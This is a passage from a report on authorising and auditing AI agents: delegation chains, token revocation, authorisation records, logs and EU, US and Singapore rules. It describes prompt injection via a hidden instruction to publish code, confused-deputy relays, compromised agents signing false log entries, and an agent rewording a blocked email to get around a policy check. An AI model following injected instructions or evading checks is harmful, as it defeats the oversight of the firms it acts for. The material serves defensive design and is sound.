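In the paper's main example, Alice may view a project's design document and change its code. She delegates to a planning agent until midnight, and the planner delegates reading to another agent, DocReader. When DocReader requests the document, the software traces the delegations back to Alice and checks her permission and DocReader's session. A third agent, Copilot, has a separate delegation for changing code. If the document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, DocReader may try to follow it but has no authority to do so.

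This protection is weaker if DocReader repeats the instruction to the planner, which can delegate to Copilot. The planner would then be a confused deputy, even though every link in the delegation chain would be valid.

Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system authorises an agent, there is a human with the necessary permission, a valid chain from that human to the agent, and a suitable session. The proof doesn't establish that each delegation covered the action. In the core model, a delegation link has no label for reading or writing. Ibrahim and Li leave it to the policy's designer to add a condition or a separate scope that restricts DocReader to reading.

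Tests of the model's speed used synthetic data with up to about 786,000 links. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, and adding agents increased the median by at most 32%. The mean more than doubled in the largest tests, which suggests that a few checks were much slower. These speeds are fast enough for ordinary office use, though they were measured on one computer with simplified organisations.

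To withdraw authority, Alice only has to remove the link to the planner. DocReader and Copilot then both fail their next check unless another valid chain connects them to a human with permission. This works only if every request goes through the check and all the systems involved trust the same graph.

### Tokens that outlive their purpose

A service can often verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but the service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A short lifetime limits this problem unless the client also has a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens while the user is absent. The Model Context Protocol allows refresh tokens, and long tasks often need them.

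Shared Signals would let an identity provider notify other services of a revocation almost immediately. South still calls revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow offline, because there is no clear way to reach every copy. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from removing its identity. A compromised agent that stays registered may get new credentials later.

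Because revocation can be slow, South suggests limiting a token by number of actions as well as by time. Suppose the invoice agent pays 12 invoices in 24 seconds, one every two seconds, and an attacker then gains control of it. The bank limits each payment to 5,000 euros but has no cumulative limit. If the token is limited only by time, the attacker can keep making payments of up to 5,000 euros until the token expires or is revoked. Limiting the token to 12 payments would prevent this.

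| Limit on the token | Payments still possible | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1,788 | 8.94 million euros |
| Five minutes | 138 | 690,000 euros |
| 15 payments | 3 | 15,000 euros |

A time limit of T seconds leaves the attacker T − 24 seconds, enough for (T − 24)/2 payments. A limit of N payments leaves N − 12 payments, however fast the agent works.

Limiting the number of payments has weaknesses too. If the firm allows 15 payments for 12 invoices, to leave room for retries, and the token has no expiry date, the three spare payments would still be available next year. The firm also has to predict how many actions the task needs, which is easy for 12 invoices but hard for open-ended research. Services that accept the same token need a shared counter, or each one may allow 15 payments. The firm would do best to set both a count and an expiry date.

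### Work that continues after revocation

Neither limit stops work that another system has already accepted. An agent may leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials passed to other agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of a worker program that handles jobs under two grants of authority, A and B. Under A, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also stop legitimate work under B.

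Zhu and Wang call an original grant a root. Root-scoped quiescence means that a withdrawn root can no longer cause new protected effects, while work under other roots may continue. Their procedure has five parts.

1. A central ledger retires the root, so that nobody can issue or extend authority under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
2. Each service that can cause an effect sets up a fence. From then on, it refuses actions under the retired root.
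3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before its fence and for anything still open. Every message between services must end in acceptance, rejection or expiry.
4. Work that also has authority under another root may continue only after a fresh authorisation under that root.
5. A verifier combines the evidence and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". Missing evidence always gives "indeterminate", however long the operator has waited.

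Suppose the finance manager withdraws the invoice agent's instruction at 4 p.m. The agent has left two payments with a scheduler, which will send them to the bank at 5 p.m., and the bank has already accepted a third. A fence at the bank would stop the two scheduled payments. The bank would still send the third, because quiescence doesn't reverse what a service accepted before its fence, but it would have to list that payment.

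Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with 17 cases in a local program. In the central comparison, an agent had scheduled an action before anyone intervened.

| Intervention | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

The system also refused a late action after a restart and an action from a process using outdated information. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separate checking program reached the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide violations.

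The comparison isolates the effect of the fence because the scheduled action was the same each time, but the demonstration was small and involved no real bank, queue or agent service. The proofs assume that the operator has a complete list of the services involved and that each one reports truthfully. With current services, many operators would probably get an "indeterminate" result. Under both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancelling a task is a request and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped.

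### The case for existing standards

One argument against these proposals is that an agent calling an outside service is a client like any other, so using existing standards better matters more than creating new ones. Workload identity already gives a program short-lived cryptographic credentials in place of a stored password. OAuth can limit what the program does, and token exchange can identify both the user and the program.

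South largely agrees for the simplest deployments. The OpenID paper concludes that existing methods work well when an agent acts within one organisation, or one trust domain, while its user is present. An example is an employee's assistant that consults the company's customer database and updates a project tool. If that assistant impersonates the employee or holds a token that gives access to every file, the firm has probably configured it badly.

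The argument is weaker when work crosses organisations. SPIFFE, a common standard for workload identity, relies on whoever controls the computers to vouch for the program running on them, and an outside bank can't inspect the firm's computers. In another of South's examples, a financial adviser's agent combines data from a user's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, which share no identity provider. Token exchange can connect them in principle, but the rules for a chain of agents are still unsettled, as the drafts by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness show.

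Workload identity also can't stop a correctly identified agent from following a fraudster's instruction. Better tokens would not prevent the payroll inference, since every retrieval in that example was authorised. They also would not recall a payment the bank had already accepted.

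## What an authorisation record must contain

Once a payment has gone through, the firm may have to show who allowed it. An activity log, which lists what an agent did, often can't show that. Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill for 9,000 euros from Supplier A. It asks the finance manager, who approves, and it then pays. Its activity log might contain these lines:

```
14:02:10  read_invoice   INV-2087
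14:02:12  match_order    PO-611
14:02:13  send_message   finance-manager
14:31:40  start_payment  9000 EUR, Supplier A
14:31:42  bank_response  accepted
```

The log shows that the agent wrote to the finance manager and paid half an hour later. It does not contain the manager's answer, so the agent could have produced the same five lines after a refusal. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same problem in financial systems, where logs typically record "payment executed" without linking it to the user's intent, the approvals or the delegation.

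An authorisation record for this payment needs at least eight fields. The last column gives a question that nobody could answer from the record without that field.

| Field | Entry for this payment | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm, on the finance manager's instruction of that morning | For whom was the agent acting? |
| Agent | The invoice agent, with the versions of its model and tools | Which agent paid, and was it the version the firm had tested? |
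| Scope and version | Supplier payments, version 3 | Was the limit 5,000 euros that day, or did the firm change it later? |
| Rule applied | Ask above 5,000 euros on one invoice; ask above 8,000 euros to one supplier in 30 days | Why did this payment need approval? |
| Approval | The finance manager, for this invoice, amount and account | Did a person, a classifier or nobody allow it? |
| Time | Approval at 14:31:05, payment at 14:31:40 | Did the approval come first? |
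| Action | Pay 9,000 euros to Supplier A's registered account for invoice 2087, which totals 9,000 euros | Is this the payment the manager approved? |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment | Did the payment go through? |

The payment needed approval under two rules, because 9,000 euros also exceeds the limit for one supplier in 30 days. If the record listed only the first rule, an auditor could not tell whether the manager had agreed to exceed the second limit.

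The approval field must identify someone who can answer for the decision. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. If a classifier had approved this payment, the record would also need to name the person or policy that authorised it to do so.

An authorisation record must include software versions, which are easy to overlook. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) follows one email from a support agent through identity checks, authorisation and an evidence package that a customer can verify. None of these steps establishes which model, tool descriptions or components were in use, so they would all run the same way if someone had replaced one of the agent's software components the day before.

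Published proposals contain similar fields. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives a sample approval that names the human analyst, the agent and version 1.3 of the policy, and carries three signatures. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the full delegation chain and the exact policy clauses, so that an auditor can rerun the decision and compare the outcome.

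### Records from several parties

Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the information between four types of record:

- interaction records, for prompts, approvals and refusals
- action records, for tool calls and other requests at the point where they take effect
- delegation records, for who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits
- authorisation transition records, for changes such as a new approval, a revocation or an expiry.

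A shared identifier links all the records of one task, and each record refers to the event that led to it. In one sample, a user's approval changes an agent's scope from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. An auditor who replays such changes in order can reconstruct the agent's authority at any moment.

Each party writes its own records. The bank would record the request it received, whatever the agent's log contains. This matters because an agent's records of its own actions can be useful but cannot by themselves give an outsider proof.

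In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The request passes from the user's agent through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Linked records could show which of the three agents departed from the request, and therefore whom to ask for a refund. This would not work if a service refused to record what happened or if all the parties colluded.

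The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined in July 2026.

### The five dimensions of an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. They write it as

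V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record, which they call a dimension.

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Auditor's question | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields preserved for each |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; how much is missing |
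| ν, "comply" or "violate" | Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay before a violation can be detected |
| r, the responsible component or chain | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of chain recovered |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A level from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

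The two measures of action recoverability can differ widely. Suppose reconstructing a payment requires its amount, recipient, account and time. A log that records only the time of each of a day's 12 payments covers 100% of the actions but preserves 25% of the required fields.

Lifecycle coverage means recording the events around an action. In one example, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did the task properly or found a way around the block.

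Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets thresholds for seven of the ten measures. The other three, detection delay, average chain length and verification time, describe the quality of an audit and the resources it requires. Each deployer sets its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high they should be. They also argue only informally that five dimensions are sufficient.

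### Rules that a record cannot settle

The framework covers structural rules, which software can check, such as "payments on invoices above 5,000 euros need approval". Checking a rule π against a record L gives one of three results: comply, violate or ⊥, which means undecidable. Let F_π be the set of fields the rule needs. Nian and colleagues prove that if some field f in F_π is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then

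π(L) = ⊥

The proof is that a verdict requires every field in F_π, and the entries do not contain f even when combined, so they cannot support one. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, but in practice it means that more entries can't make up for a missing field. For example, a log may list 10,000 payments with their amounts but no invoice numbers. Two payments of 4,500 euros to one supplier could then be for separate invoices or be halves of a 9,000 euro invoice that needed approval.

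*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies the same test to anyone who claims that an agent follows a policy. The claimant must produce the policy's text, the version in force and the relevant records. If a required field is missing, the answer is "undecidable", not "yes".

The fields an authorisation record must contain depend on the facts of each payment, so requiring the same fields in every case is a little too strict. For example, a payment of 300 euros on an invoice for 300 needs no approval under the invoice rule, so an auditor can confirm that it complied even if the record has no approval field.

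Empty fields are also ambiguous. If a 9,000 euro payment has no approval entry, a reader can't tell whether nobody approved it or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase explicitly, although they treat this as an open problem. A firm can reduce the ambiguity by always filling in the field, with "not required" or "refused" where that applies.

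Some rules cannot be checked from the record alone, however many fields it has. Nian and colleagues give the example "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". To check this rule, someone has to interpret the agent's words.

### Four levels of integrity

An auditor also has to know whether anyone has altered the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels:

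- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: the system prevents deletion and reordering but does not bind the entries together cryptographically.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry depends on the one before it, so a change breaks the later links.
- Level 3, signed: a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

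Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a hash chain. If eᵢ is the i-th entry in a fixed format and hᵢ is its hash, then

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes the entry for the 9,000 euro payment, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it.

A hash chain still verifies after losing its newest entries, because the remaining links are intact. Someone who controls the whole log can also change an entry and recompute every later hash. An outsider can detect either problem only by checking the log against a hash copied earlier.

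Signing a log later protects it only from that moment on, and doesn't show whether anyone changed it before. The four levels also don't specify who holds the signing key. If the agent's own software holds it, a compromised agent can sign false entries, and the record would still be at Level 3.

### Evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, each from a tool they built themselves.

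Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program that looks for security flaws in code without running it. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them, or 44%, as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept the model's output without validating it. The researchers argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

That is reasonable, but the scan measured security and did not test whether anyone could audit these agents. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier, and the full set probably includes some that are not real flaws. When a later version of the scanner was run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automated triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plug-ins, so the other projects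 may have a lower false-positive rate. Several of the six projects are also research software, including a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, so they are weak evidence about commercial products.

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call, scans its arguments and applies the deployer's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

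Aegis records each call's arguments, output, time and decision in a signed hash chain, which puts it at Level 3. This is good evidence that checked and tamper-evident execution is practical. However, the 8.3 milliseconds do not include waiting for a person, and the steps that Nian and colleagues list for this figure don't include saving the record to disk. Aegis also identifies the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain back to the principal, so it only partly meets one of their five conditions.

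The third tool, implicit execution tracing, helps when the logs are missing. It uses a secret key to slightly change how each agent chooses its words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the units of text a model produces) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

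That is far too unreliable to assign responsibility for a payment. The method also works only if the deployer set it up before the agents wrote the text, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the pattern. It may show which agent drafted a payment request, but it can't show whether the finance manager approved the request. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery can't restore a field that nobody recorded.

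No single system in these tests produced a full verdict from start to finish. The results are much stronger evidence that good records are practical to keep than of how often deployed agents lack them.

### Recording the decision before the action

After an incident, a firm may be unable to work out why its system allowed a payment, because the scope, the supplier register and the running totals may all have changed. Fatmi argues that investigators can then observe an action's effects but not reconstruct the decision behind it. In Faramesh, the startup's system in which tools accept only signed approvals, the checker therefore saves each decision before the action runs.

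The sample record for an email contains a hash of the requested action, version 12 of the policies, a hash of the system's state, the decision to refer the email to a person, the time and the previous record's hash. Rerunning the check with the same inputs gives the same decision, while rerunning it with a stricter policy gives a refusal. An investigator can therefore rerun past checks to find out whether a new rule would have stopped an action. The state hash can only confirm that a saved copy of the state is the right one, so the firm has to keep the copy too.

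Faramesh puts each request into a standard form before hashing it, so differently worded requests for the same email produce the same hash. In a test with a million duplicate requests, it never carried out an action twice. This would help prevent double payments, as long as the request includes something like an invoice number to distinguish two genuine payments of the same amount.

Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal running, which by the paper's definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults deliberately introduced during the test, but does not show what happened in those cases.

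Recording an authorisation before the agent acts is useful only if the record survives a failure. In Shaw's example, an agent gets permission to refund 450 dollars and issues the refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The shortened chain still verifies, so an auditor who looks for the refund finds no record of it and no sign that one is missing.

Shaw tested a decision service that saves each decision to disk before it answers. If the service can't save the entry, it returns an error and no decision. The agent's software then either refuses the call or runs it and saves a marker that the call ran without a decision. The default is to let the call run, so a firm that wants refusal has to choose it.

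In 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system while clients sent 155,946 requests. Every decision a client received was in the chain exactly once. For comparison, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk. Over five runs with this setting, crashes lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification. This comparison is convincing because it shows the test could detect a loss. Shaw did not test a power failure.

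The chain also held 287 decisions for requests that got no answer, and 4,548 decisions that reached the client after its two-second deadline. An entry that reads "allow" therefore doesn't prove that the action ran. The invoice agent's record needs a separate entry for the result, with the same identifier as the decision. If the bank never confirms the payment, that entry should read "unknown".

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends comparing such a log, in both directions, with an independent record in which every relevant action must appear. For the invoice agent, this would be the bank statement. Each payment in the log should appear on the statement, and each payment on the statement should have an authorisation record. The second comparison would reveal a payment made without any check. The method works well for payments but less well for emails or searches, which may leave no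 independent record that the firm can obtain.

Saving the entry first limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, writing it took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. That rate is ample for paying invoices but could restrict a firm with thousands of busy agents.

### Delegation receipts

The records so far are under the deployer's control. If a user and a deployer disagree about what the user allowed, the deployer's account may be the only evidence. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a receipt before the agent starts:

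1. The deployer shows the user its instructions to the agent, with a proposed scope, prohibitions and time window.
2. The user reviews them and signs the receipt with a private key.
3. Software submits the receipt to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and proof that the receipt is in the log.
4. The agent may begin only after it has confirmed this proof.
5. Before each action, the agent's software runs up to 15 checks. A single failure stops the action, and the software logs the reason.

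The receipt includes a hash of the deployer's instructions. If the deployer changes them later, the hashes no longer match and the agent has to stop. Other checks cover revocation, the signature, the time window, the scope and the prohibitions. Optional checks detect a change of model, tools or the user's role, or a sub-agent whose scope is wider than its parent's.

Nelson requires the log to include refused actions as well as permitted ones. An agent influenced by a prompt injection may attempt unusual actions that the checks refuse, and these attempts could be the first sign of an attack.

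The receipt would be most useful to a consumer whose agent runs on another company's service. The invoice agent's firm is both principal and deployer, so a receipt would mainly help it convince outsiders such as auditors. The scope's required fields hold only operation-resource pairs, so the 5,000 euro limit has no standard place in them.

The draft has other weak points. One optional check rejects actions prompted by untrusted sources, such as an email, but it runs only if the action specifies its source. The rules on reusing a receipt are also inconsistent. The description prohibits only simultaneous use, but the algorithm rejects any second use in a session, which would stop the invoice agent after one payment. Because the agent's own software runs the checks, a compromised agent could ignore the outcome. Nelson proposes adding protected hardware and controls in the operating system to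 address this.

The draft is at an early stage. Nelson filed revision 10 in June 2026 as an independent, informational submission, so it is neither a standard nor the product of an IETF working group. It expires on 15 December 2026 unless Nelson renews it. Nelson's company, Authproof, has an alpha prototype that passes 1,305 tests but only simulates the hardware check on the model.

The IETF's *References to draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts* lists nine other drafts that cite that draft. This is weak evidence of support, because so many drafts cover the same topic. Minutes from a June 2026 meeting of the IETF's OAuth group record 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, an "overwhelming amount".

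*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, one of the nine, is an IETF submission in which an authorised person approves one exact action. The approval works only once, and whoever initiates the action may not approve it. This suits the 9,000 euro payment better than a receipt for the whole task, because it ties the manager's approval to a particular invoice.

### Privacy, staff monitoring and storage

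The fields that make a payment auditable also reveal a lot about people. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that prompts and responses often contain personal or confidential information. The identifier that links records across services also lets those services link a user's activities. Even an entry that contains only a hash reveals that an interaction happened at a certain time.

They suggest keeping the content in a restricted store and putting only its hash in any shared log. The firm could then delete the content once it was no longer needed, without breaking the chain. But a plain hash hides little if the content is easy to guess. Someone who knows the format of an entry could compute the hash for every plausible amount until one matched, unless the firm had added a random secret value. Once the firm deletes the content, it can also no longer check any rule that depended on it.

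*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a stricter design, which stores the names of an action's parameters but has no place for their values. Such a record could show that a payment had an amount, but not whether the amount was below 5,000 euros. The spending rule would therefore be undecidable under Nian and colleagues' proposition. They acknowledge the conflict with laws that require firms to minimise personal data, and offer possible solutions, none of them tested.

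Limiting who can see the record helps without removing fields. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a separate view for each role. An auditor would see policy versions and credential scopes, while a person affected by an action would see only the part that concerns them, along with the claimed basis for the action and a remedy. But the full record still exists, and a thief or a curious administrator might reach it.

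Kühlewind and Birkholz discuss the privacy of users, but the records also track employees. The entry for the 9,000 euro payment shows that the finance manager took 29 minutes to answer. A year of such entries would show when each manager was at work, how quickly they responded and how often they refused. Some of this is useful for oversight, since a manager who approves every payment within two seconds is probably not reading the requests. But an employer could also use the data to rank staff by speed, which would encourage them to approve requests without reading them. A firm can reduce this risk by barring the use of approval times in performance reviews and letting only auditors see the times for named individuals.

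Storage costs depend mostly on how much context the firm keeps. At Shaw's maximum of 58.5 decisions a second, a service would make about 5 million decisions a day, and 2-kilobyte records of them would take up about 10 gigabytes a day. Keeping a 64-kilobyte copy of the system's state with each decision, the default size in Fatmi's tests, would add more than 320 gigabytes a day. The invoice agent makes so few payments that the firm could keep everything, so privacy is a better reason than cost to keep less.

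### Valid approvals of bad decisions

A complete record can prove that someone gave permission without showing that they should have. Nelson concedes that a signed receipt does not ensure that what a user authorised matches what they intended. For example, a user who lets an agent write to a calendar may not want it to delete all existing events.

The same gap could affect the firm if a clerk copies the fraudster's account number into the register and the finance manager then approves the 3,200 euro payment. All eight fields in the record would be correct, the signatures would be valid, and the manager would be entitled to approve the payment. The record would prove that the payment was authorised, even though the money went to a fraudster.

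The decision is easier to judge if the firm also keeps the question as the manager saw it. If the question mentioned the change of account, a reviewer could ask why the manager did not check it. If it didn't, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the question. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this evidence. Dykstra warns that a model's explanation may be fluent without reflecting what produced its output, so if the agent notes that it "verified the new account", the record would need a link to that check.

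## Who must set the scope and keep the record

At least four parties could write an agent's decision scope or keep its authorisation records. The model developer trains the model, the agent builder writes the harness and connects the tools, the deployer puts the agent to use, and the user gives it tasks. Suppose a staffing agency licenses an agent that reads job applications, ranks them and invites the top-ranked candidates to interviews. One company trained the model, another built the agent, the agency is the deployer, and one of its recruiters is the user.

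### What each party can see and control

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text and tool requests that pass through its model | The model's training, and any tools that run on the developer's servers |
| Agent builder | The agent's code, and its traces if the builder hosts it | Which tools, checks and logs exist, and their default settings |
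| Deployer | Its own policies, staff roles and business records, and any logs the builder makes available | Credentials, limits, approvers and how long to keep records |
| User | The request and whatever the screen shows | The task, the answers to approval requests and usually a way to stop the agent |

The agency knows that only a senior recruiter may reject a candidate. The builder knows whether the software records rejections, and if it doesn't, the agency has no log to keep. The model developer may process every application, but it can't tell who has the right to reject candidates unless the prompt includes that information.

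The deployer is therefore best placed to write the scope, and the builder has to provide the means to enforce and record it. The user can narrow the scope for a particular task but shouldn't be able to widen it. These roles often overlap. Anthropic trains Claude and also builds Claude Code, and a firm that writes its own agent around someone else's model is both builder and deployer.

The deployer's control also shrinks when its agent deals with other organisations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three tiers of deployment. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. The staffing agency can change its own agent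 at will. On a shared recruitment platform, it would have to rely on the platform's rules to get records of what other agents did. If candidates send their own agents to apply through the open internet, the agency can neither limit those agents nor demand their logs.

### The EU AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most of these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, the agent builder is the provider. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An agency that built its own recruiting agent would be both. The model developer has separate duties, such as giving builders technical information about the model. The Act also covers providers outside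 the Union that place a system on the Union's market (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

For high-risk systems, the 2024 text sets the following duties:

- Logging (Article 12): the provider must design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and allow the provider and deployer to monitor the system.
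- Human oversight (Article 14): the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- Overseers (Article 26): the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Retention (Articles 19 and 26): the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

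An activity log could probably satisfy the logging duty by listing the applications the agent read, the ranks it gave and the invitations it sent, without showing who approved a rejection. The oversight duty requires that people can step in, but not that they approve each action beforehand. The nearest equivalent to a decision scope is the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and the deployer must respect. That purpose might be "ranking job applicants", which is far broader than a scope for one agency.

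The words "under their control" also matter for agents. If the staffing agent runs on the builder's servers, the builder may hold all the logs and the agency none. A candidate who complains after eight months might find that both have lawfully deleted any logs they had. The agency can avoid this by requiring access to the logs and a longer retention period in its contract with the builder, subject to data protection law.

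### Which agents the duties cover, and from when

High-risk status depends mainly on what a system is for, so even a highly autonomous agent may fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The staffing agent is covered because it ranks applicants. An agent that only converted applications to a standard format might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, provided it did not profile people. The list does not include paying supplier invoices or ordinary coding and office work.

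A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. For example, a firm that buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants could take on the provider's duties under Article 25, including the duty to build in logging, even though it may be unable to alter the software. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

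Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including their safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, narrows the meaning of "safety component". Its recitals exclude systems meant only to assist users, automate work or make a service more efficient, and most office agents fit that description.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. So as of December 2026, the Act does not yet require any agent's provider or deployer to meet the log and oversight duties listed above.

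A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The staffing agency could put its agent into service in November 2027 and initially avoid the rules. How long it remains exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the agent's model counts as a significant change, because developers often release new models.

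The amended Act also lets authorities fine companies that breach Article 25's duties to share information along the supply chain. Under the 2024 text, for example, a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider. The amendments also let the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, order an operator to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance.

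Other duties already apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Act's transparency rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For example, a customer service agent must normally make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. This disclosure does not cover what the agent has authority to promise. Existing laws, such as those on accounting records and personal data, still apply when an agent does the work.

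### Official guidance in the United States and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from February, outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It received over 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites feedback and presents a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

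NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws partly on those comments, advises companies to stop lending people's credentials to agents and to give each agent its own identity, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, which existing standards allow. The post warns against running an agent under an employee's local computer account, which is another form of impersonation.

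Agents can also ask users for more information during a task, and a badly designed or compromised agent could ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol warns builders not to request sensitive information this way. An outside service has little control over whether its customers share passwords with their agents.

Singapore has a more complete framework, though it is not binding law. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January as a best-practice guide (CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*). It released version 1.5 in May and a further update in June. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, and divide responsibilities clearly among their own staff and outside vendors. People should approve high-stakes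 or irreversible actions, and users should know what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they themselves are responsible for.

Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that build systems on them, which helps when neither would otherwise accept responsibility for a missing log. It also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which can reveal when they are approving its actions carelessly.

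The framework's main definition is less helpful for questions of authority. IMDA defines an agent's "action-space", which it also calls "authority" or "capabilities", by the agent's tools and their permissions. By this definition, an agent whose access token covers the payroll folder has authority to open it, even if its task is only to summarise a contract.

A project at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) comes closer to an authorisation record. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that MAS is still developing a system with financial and AI companies to verify an agent's identity and authority before each transaction and keep auditable records. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is also revising its frameworks to deal with more autonomous agents.

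### A register of agents

An organisation can't assign responsibility for agents it has lost track of. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running, often after the person who gave it has moved on. The agent stores the instruction but not the reason for it. They propose a register with four entries for each agent, which the staffing agency could fill in like this:

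| Entry | Staffing agent |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of recruitment, by name |
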